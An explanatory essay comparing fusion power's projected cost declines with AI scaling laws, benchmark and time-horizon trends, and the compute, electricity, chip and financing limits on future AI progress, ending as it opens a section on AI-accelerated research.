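Fusion companies have no cost record to extrapolate, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Forecasters have usually assumed that costs will fall by 8% to 20% each time cumulative capacity doubles. Lingxi Tang, Tobias Schmidt and two colleagues at ETH Zurich argued in *Nature Energy* in March 2026 that 2–8% is more realistic. Tang described this as the first evidence-based range for fusion, according to Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology.

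The researchers estimated fusion's experience rate by comparing future plants with technologies that have a cost record. Among those technologies, experience rates tend to be low when each unit is large, the design is complex, and builders have to adapt it to each site or customer. Solar modules are small, simple and made in millions of identical copies, while nuclear reactors are nearly the opposite. The researchers asked fusion experts to rate future magnetic and laser fusion plants on these three traits, then looked at the experience rates of technologies with similar ratings. Almost all the experts rated fusion as extremely complex. They expected the plants to be large but to need only an intermediate amount of customisation.

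The difference between the two ranges is large. Suppose a company builds 128 fusion plants of the same size, which is seven doublings from the first.

| Experience rate | Cost of the 128th plant, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 2% | 87% |
| 8% | 56% |
| 20% | 21% |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building the SPARC tokamak, plans to build its first power plant, of up to 400 megawatts, in Virginia. Together, 128 plants of that size would have somewhat less capacity than all of France's reactors. If Tang and colleagues are right, the industry could build that many and still cut its costs by less than half. Tang has questioned whether fusion is the best use of public money for reducing carbon emissions.

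A Commonwealth spokesperson replied that the study had judged whole plants "from the top down" when it should have looked at each component, and that it had overestimated the cost of customisation. Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive, said that his company had already cut the cost of every component it makes, and that the researchers had not contacted him or anyone else building a machine. Flanakin, who relays these replies, works for an advocacy group and is plainly sympathetic to the company. Mumgaard also cited France, which switched to nuclear power in two decades, as proof that many plants can be built quickly. France did build its reactors quickly, but they didn't get cheaper as more were built.

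The objection about components is more serious. Suppose factory-made parts account for 30% of a plant's cost and get 20% cheaper with each doubling, while construction and everything else get only 2% cheaper. After seven doublings the whole plant costs about a third less, an overall rate of 5.5% per doubling, which is within the researchers' range. If the parts account for 70% of the cost, the plant becomes 59% cheaper, or about 12% per doubling.

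The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of a fusion plant a factory can make. Solar developers face a smaller version of this problem, because the cost of wiring, land and installation has fallen more slowly than the cost of modules. A single experimental machine like SPARC can't show how costs change as more plants are built. The first real evidence will be the price of the second and third power plants, if Commonwealth or one of its rivals builds them.

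## Large AI models since 2018

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve along a curve much like the cost curves for solar panels and chips. Their error falls at a fairly steady rate as they are trained with more computation. These patterns, called scaling laws, are the main reason AI companies think they can predict what more spending will achieve.

A language model learns by predicting text. Given part of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and spent the next five years making bigger ones. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

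The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), a long-standing critic of this approach, wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had bet around half a trillion dollars on it by February 2025. He didn't explain how he reached that figure, which is about five times the usual estimate for self-driving cars. Elon Musk, one of the approach's supporters, predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, but that didn't happen.

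### How error falls with compute

Researchers call a language model's error its loss. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over text the model did not see in training. A model that typically gives the right token a 25% chance has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gives it 50% has about 0.69.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When they chose the model size well and had enough data, the loss *L* fell with training compute *C* as *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The model's exact shape had little effect on the loss.

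| Increase in training compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% |
| 70 times (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 19% |
| 1,000 times | 29% |
| About 1 million times | 50% |

The formula held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, a longer run than most cost curves for chips or solar panels. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending, but they noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. The loss can't reach zero because some text is unpredictable, such as the name that follows "My sister's name is."

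### Right about the trend, wrong about the recipe

The same study recommended that companies use a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as big on only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies roughly followed this advice and built ever larger models, training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher, and needed less compute to run.

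Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used the same training schedule for every run, whatever its length. Training works best if the adjustments to a model shrink towards the end of its run, so models that had seen little text looked worse than they would have with a schedule designed for them. Most of the models in the experiments were also very small. The trend in models' error was real, but the mistake had led companies to use their compute inefficiently for two years.

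Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. With the fitted values of 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*, ten times the compute reduces the loss above *E* by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

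These values are less certain than they first appeared. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and challenged the original margins of error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local, with slopes that can change from one range of models to another.

### Is this expensive progress?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that AI scaling curves show "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, then under Kaplan's formula the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast. Ord told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI companies had already used a million times as much compute to halve the error.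 He thought they might halve it again, but that a third halving would probably be out of reach.

The factor of a million is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, including any part that no model could remove. Ord noticed that the curve in Hoffmann and colleagues' study bends, and took this as a sign that scaling was even worse than Kaplan's formula implied, which is correct for the total loss. But a floor that no model could get below would explain the bend. The loss above that floor would then fall much faster, though each halving would still take 90 times as much compute.

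The usual reply is that small falls in loss have brought large gains in ability. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column below converts each loss into a typical probability for the right token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

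| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI says the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully in written steps |
| About 0.76 (a 2026 model) | 47% | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |

In the table, GPT-4 is seven percentage points away from a system that helps mathematicians with unsolved problems. The loss doesn't explain the whole difference between them, because OpenAI had also changed how it ran its models and how it trained them after they had learned to predict text.

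A small improvement could matter so much because mistakes compound over a long task. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. The difference barely changes an average over all tokens.

Ord accepted much of this. He wrote that the benefits of AI could grow faster than its technical measures, and that Kaplan's curve excited AI companies because they could still increase their spending enormously. The disagreement is therefore about how much each further reduction in error is worth, which no scaling law measures. Altman's claim about the rising value of intelligence concerned this same issue, but it was untested.

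### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, several of whom had helped discover the scaling laws, published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* in 2022. They pointed out that a model's overall loss falls smoothly as it grows, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters correctly added two three-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time.

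They compared this to the weather. A forecaster can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain next Tuesday. They still thought scaling laws "de-risk" investment, because a company can expect a bigger model to be better at most things even if it can't say in advance which ones.

Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 30% to 53% and then to 95%, its score goes from under 1% to 8% and then to about 81%, which is close to GPT-3's pattern. Scoring each digit separately would have given some warning of the jump. But most useful work has a similar threshold. For example, a program that is nearly right often doesn't run.

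In 2026, OpenAI still could not predict a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which skills would appear at which loss. He expects new skills as the loss approaches 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Forecasting test scores

Researchers have also tried to forecast scores on particular tests, and their results seem at first to conflict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small changes to an experiment could also alter the trend, and one test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one research group's data but a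 smooth one in another's.

Later that year, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues got much better results by predicting scores directly from compute (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). They worked at Apple, where they could train all the models themselves in a consistent way. Their formula is −ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*, where *C* is compute and *Q* is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If ten times the compute halves −ln *Q*, successive tenfold increases raise a score of 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. Scores therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

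The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict larger models' scores on twelve tests. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics, was 5.6. This is impressive accuracy, but the largest model used only 6.7 times as much compute as the models used to make the forecast, whereas GPT-4 used 70 times as much as GPT-3. The predictions also covered only models with up to 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3.

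The two studies differ mostly in how much control the forecaster has. A company that keeps its data and methods the same can probably predict its next model's score on a familiar test. Prediction is harder for someone comparing models from different sources.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied that harder case with about 7,000 versions of publicly available models. They estimated roughly the best score developers could reach with a given amount of compute, then checked the estimates against newer models. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that beat the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the share they expected. The main exception was mathematics, where developers kept getting better results from the same compute. Forecasts based only on compute would therefore have been too low for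 the subject in which AI was about to improve most.

### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines several dozen tests into one score, on a scale that puts GPT-5 at 150. The points have no natural meaning, so a rise from 125 to 150 doesn't mean that models have become 20% more intelligent.

| Model | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
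| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

According to Epoch AI, progress on the index nearly doubled in speed around April 2024 and has been nearly linear since. Epoch's model pages now list a best score of 173. No company has kept the lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that GPT-4 led for about a year, but that the lead then changed 17 times by July 2026, with the median model holding it for about seven weeks. This supports the part of the argument from investment that relies on many competitors, since progress hasn't depended on any one of them.

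Several tests that researchers designed to be hard stayed hard for little more than a year. The first two final scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page, which also gives the best result so far on each test. The figures in the last row come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the puzzle tests.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | 16% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 96% |
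| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 12% (GPT-5 mini, August 2025) | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar interactive games | 0.5% (best in March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

GPT-5 mini was not the best model of its day, so its score makes the gain in mathematics look somewhat larger than it was. Epoch AI also had to correct errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems before it could trust the results. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that managed its working memory using a method OpenAI designed.

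METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure how much work a model can take on, which an employer can't learn from a test score. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 results, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

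People who use the same data disagree about how fast the horizon is growing because they start from different years. The UK's AI Security Institute made its own estimate using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from the models' results instead of timing people. The last column shows how long it would take at each rate to go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours.

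| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to reach month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months |
| AI Security Institute, 80% success | 4.2 months | 14 months |
| *BRIDGE* | About 6 months | 20 months |

A change in the test can also look like a change in AI. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven models on METR's old and new sets of tasks. A model with twice another's horizon on the old set had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. At that ratio, replacing the tasks would by itself shorten a six-month doubling time to five months. The margin of error is wide, and the effect may be much smaller. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The growth since GPT-4 is far too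 large for these changes to explain, but a forecaster who needs a date can't choose between ten months and twenty-two on the present evidence.

### More compute or better methods?

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute, with somewhat more than half of the gain coming from the growth in compute itself. Outsiders can no longer check this well, because companies have mostly stopped publishing the figures. The 2026 audit that compared METR's task sets found only seven systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

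The biggest change in method came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. They learn to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards attempts that reach the right result. Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

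OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. According to Epoch AI, competition left OpenAI too little time for the extra experiments and data that reinforcement learning on the larger model would have needed, so it improved a smaller one.

OpenAI's published losses, which measure its models' error in predicting text, suggest how much the new methods mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Over almost the same period, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 28 points. If the figures are right, OpenAI's models became much more capable without getting much better at predicting text.

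Ord suspects the flat stretch is partly a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during those years. Tokens that contain more text are harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay the same while the model improves. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the flat stretch. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also concedes that written reasoning doesn't lower the loss at all, even though it makes models far more capable.

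Compute and method are hard to separate in reasoning models, because the method works by using more compute. *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025), an essay on reinforcement learning, found mainly that most of the gains came from letting models think for longer. A company pays for training once, but for longer thinking every time somebody asks a question. Ord therefore expected slower progress than people who counted only on more compute did. Over the following year, the index kept rising at about the same rate.

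The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and it fell steeply in 2026. The company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI systems doing some of the research. So money improved performance, but in different ways at different times. A forecaster who relied only on Kaplan's curve in 2022 would have correctly predicted that models would improve, but not the main reason they improved from 2024 to 2025.

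### Where progress looks smaller

METR's usual measure uses a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for most jobs. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it found a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. In an essay summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. This would explain part of the gap, because the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The model's actual 80% horizon was much shorter, so it must have failed at many short tasks for reasons other than their length. According to the AI Security Institute, 80% horizons are also growing quickly.

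Some abilities have lagged behind mathematics and programming. New employees routinely improve with practice, but AI systems struggled to do so in a test based on a complex board game, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in a test of ordinary computer use, by OpenAI's own figures, and took about 40 minutes on each. By November, Anthropic was claiming 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer version of that test, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so the gap in computer use may not last long.

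Marcus predicted some of this unevenness in 2025, when he argued that reasoning models would do best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of answers, and would have more trouble with open-ended problems. Nearly all the tests on which AI systems now score near the maximum have answers that a computer can check, so these results probably exaggerate how much AI has improved at other tasks.

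The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models had stayed level during the year on tests based on the company's real research work, even as other scores rose. This is one person's interpretation of one company's tests, and OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. But the result is hard to dismiss, because tests based on real work deserve more weight than puzzles.

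The clearest evidence from outside the laboratories comes from a study of programmers by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. This is compatible with a very large improvement in AI's coding, because writing code is only part of the work of releasing a program. If it is a third of the work, and programmers write code 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, they will release only about 27% more programs. Firms also adopt new tools slowly. Forecasts that assume better AI performance translates directly into useful output will therefore be too high.

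### The "scaling wall"

In late 2024 and early 2025, several prominent people said scaling had stopped working. The investor Marc Andreessen thought models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Marcus wrote that pure scaling had failed, citing Grok 3, which used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 but still made elementary mistakes. According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a large increase in compute, disappointed many users.

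The forecast that AI performance would hit a wall was wrong. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by more than 20 points since then, and AI systems have gone from failing most of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving all of them.

It is more accurate to say that making models bigger stopped bringing worthwhile gains for a while, at least at OpenAI, and that companies needed a new method to keep improving. Marcus had said they would need genuinely new ideas. He also recognised that reasoning models would help for a time, but greatly underestimated how much.

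The pause in building bigger models came partly from a shortage of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) explained that companies couldn't do a much larger training run, test new methods and serve their customers at the same time. It argued that these limits were already easing, and OpenAI's losses in 2026 suggest it was right. OpenAI's pause lasted less than three years, and the company had improved products to sell in the meantime, whereas tokamak physicists have waited three decades for their next bigger machine.

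Newer models aren't better in every way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many respects, and he kept using an older Anthropic model for most of his work.

In the survey behind Landymore's article, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Higher test scores don't refute them, because their answer was about reaching AGI, not about performance. It is also getting harder to say what would refute them. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the survey came out. If a much more developed version of them leads to AGI, the researchers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as scaling up the approaches of 2025.

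## How long AI spending can keep rising

Under the logarithmic rule, AI keeps improving steadily only if resources grow by a constant factor each year. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* noted that training compute was growing unusually fast, by a factor of four each year. Mobile phone use doubled each year at its fastest, and solar capacity grew by a factor of 1.5 each year in the 2000s. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* put the recent growth in compute at a factor of five each year but expected it to slow within about two years.

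Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about 2.3% of American GDP, nearly six times the Apollo program's share in its peak years. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's share, because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on ordinary computing. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would equal today's American GDP in about six years, so growth has to slow.

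### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study looked at four possible limits: electricity, chip production, data, and the delays when huge numbers of chips exchange results during training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations could be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the main obstacles, as The Decoder reported. That is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 took and 400 times as much as Grok 4. Even reaching that limit by the end of 2030 would mean a slowdown, because training compute would have to grow only about threefold a year from Grok 4.

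Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute later estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 gigawatts. Epoch AI also projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Nine gigawatts would supply nearly seven million American homes.

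Builders have kept up so far. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the doubling continues, the first 9-gigawatt site will open around the middle of 2029, a year ahead of the projection. Companies can also divide the work among several sites. Training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI's electricity, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, and the computers that serve users can be almost anywhere.

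### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 manufacturers were short of the fast memory that sits beside each processor and of the equipment that joins the two, though they could make enough processors, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported.

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if AI developers take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If all three developers grew that fast while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about three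 years. They also have to serve their customers, and Epoch AI found that customer demand was growing much faster than supply.

Construction time is another constraint. A typical cluster of AI chips takes one to two years to build, and Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Investors prefer to see what one model can do before they pay for a much larger one, so longer construction times slow growth in compute. Compute grows fivefold a year if each tenfold increase takes 17 months, but only about 2.2-fold a year if each takes three years.

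### Data

Developers have already used much of the text that people have written, and the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* expects the rest to run out around the end of the decade. Reinforcement learning gets around part of this problem because models learn from their own attempts, but the essay argues that such training may mostly bring out abilities the models already had. AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 makes that harder to believe. A shortage of data could still hold back AI in areas such as management or legal strategy, where nobody can mark a million attempts cheaply.

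### Money

The large technology companies used to pay for their data centres from profits, with plenty left over. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on the same four companies, shows that this has changed.

| First nine months of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centres and other fixed assets | $257.4 billion | $496.7 billion | +93% |
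| Cash from operations | $401.7 billion | $498.0 billion | +24% |
| Difference | $144.3 billion | $1.3 billion | −99% |

From here, spending can't grow faster than cash from operations unless the companies borrow, sell shares or use up their reserves. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta together already spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also gives a Bank of America forecast in which capital spending grows by at most about 60%, to $1,163 billion in 2027, even with a cash shortfall of $163 billion.

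Lenders are becoming as important to AI spending as customers. AI-related companies account for about 15% of American investment-grade debt, more than banks do, according to JP Morgan figures cited in Milmo's *'We could hit a wall'* (2026). A fall in confidence could raise the cost of the next data centre even if the last one was profitable.

Spending would probably not collapse at once. Google's parent, Alphabet, has committed to over $1 trillion in future purchases and leases, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. But Oracle told investors that its capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029.

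The companies that develop the models have much more revenue than they did a year ago. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. If that is right, its revenue now exceeds its spending on computing and infrastructure, which is close to $40 billion a year. Fusion laboratories had no comparable revenue from customers when Congress cut their budgets.

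Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that companies whose revenue triples or quadruples each year would normally grow more slowly as they approach the size of the world's largest firms. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from $65 billion, it would reach about $1.8 trillion in three years, roughly twice Amazon's current annual revenue.

Investors and analysts also disagree about what would justify the spending. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that only AGI could justify the sums proposed for the next decade, as Milmo reports. The analyst Benedict Evans replied that AI could transform advertising, search and software without becoming AGI. He said the spending was large but not impossible, since oil and gas extraction takes about $600 billion a year. The four companies' budgets have since passed that figure. If Evans is right, AI spending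 can stay very high for decades, but it can't keep multiplying.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data and power can probably continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives that this growth might not continue include a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

### Soon or much later

Because of these limits, some forecasters think AGI will probably arrive either within several years or much later. Developers are now reaching new levels of compute very quickly. If one of those levels is enough for AGI, they will probably find out soon, but if none is, each further tenfold increase will take much longer.

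Suppose, as an illustration, that each tenfold rise in training compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a year contains log₁₀ *g* tenfold rises, so the yearly chance of AGI is 1 − 0.9^(log₁₀ *g*).

| Yearly growth in compute | Time for a tenfold rise | Chance of AGI per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 7% | 52% |
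| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 4% | 34% |
| 1.3 times | 8.8 years | 1% | 11% |

If each tenfold rise in compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI, four more years of fivefold annual growth would give a chance of about 26%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then and growth drops to 1.3 times a year, it would take about 25 years to add another 26% chance. The 10% is invented, but the contrast between fast and slow growth hardly depends on it. With a 30% chance per tenfold rise, the chance of AGI each year would be 22% under fast growth and 4% under slow growth.

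This is a simplified version of Davidson's compute trials, without his rule that each failure lowers the chance of the next success. It shares their main weakness of treating growth in compute as the only thing that matters. Existing chips remain usable after growth slows, so researchers in 2035 could have thousands of times as much computing power for experiments as researchers had in 2020. One of them might find a much better method without a larger training run. The yearly chance would fall as steeply as in the table only if useful ideas also became harder to find or depended on ever larger experiments.

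A slowdown could also end the investment. If the chance of success is 1% a year, it takes about 69 years for success to become more likely than not, and investors who expected results by 2030 may not wait that long.

### A forecast with slower growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress in AI agents, as measured by METR's time horizon. The estimate started from the period between 2019 and 2025, when time horizons and the compute used for research and training both grew at steady rates.

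Their model has two equations. The first, *Y* = *F*(*AC*), makes the time horizon *Y* depend on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. The second describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, *λ* measures how much additional experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Eventually, *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*, so algorithms improve quickly only while experimental compute grows quickly. If compute growth halves, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

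As a check on the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the model is right, time horizon should rise with compute at the same rate in both families, and a shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation. But the largest systems did slightly worse than the fitted line predicted, and two families are a small sample.

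They then used OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long software tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. A model that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

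The projected dates are already outdated. From the 16-hour horizon that METR measured in March 2026, even the slow trend since 2019 would reach a horizon of one working month by early 2028, before the slowdown begins. The result for 80% success may hold up better because those horizons are much shorter. The proportional rule is the most useful part, since forecasters can use it to convert any assumption about future compute into a delay.

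The rule depends on the model's strong assumption that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing the research. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow progress only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which is about where they are now.

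### Can better algorithms replace compute?

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table shows two possible results for effective compute if growth in compute falls from 5x a year to 1.3x a year, assuming that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year.

| | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Speed of progress |
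|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3 times | 15 times | 100% |
| Algorithms improve as fast as before | 3 times | 3.9 times | 50% |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 16% |

Most of the disagreement is about which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which supports the more optimistic row. But OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that good methods are expensive to find.

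*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 3 to 10 times a year depending on whether they include only the first stage of training or every later improvement too. One study it cites found gains of 2.5 times a year in the largest models but only 1.5 times in small ones. If better methods help mostly at large scale, a shortage of compute will slow algorithmic progress too. Attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive.

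On this evidence, algorithms would probably soften a slowdown in compute without cancelling it.

### AI that speeds up its own research

An AI system that is good at research could help build a better one, which could help build an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this loop would become strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

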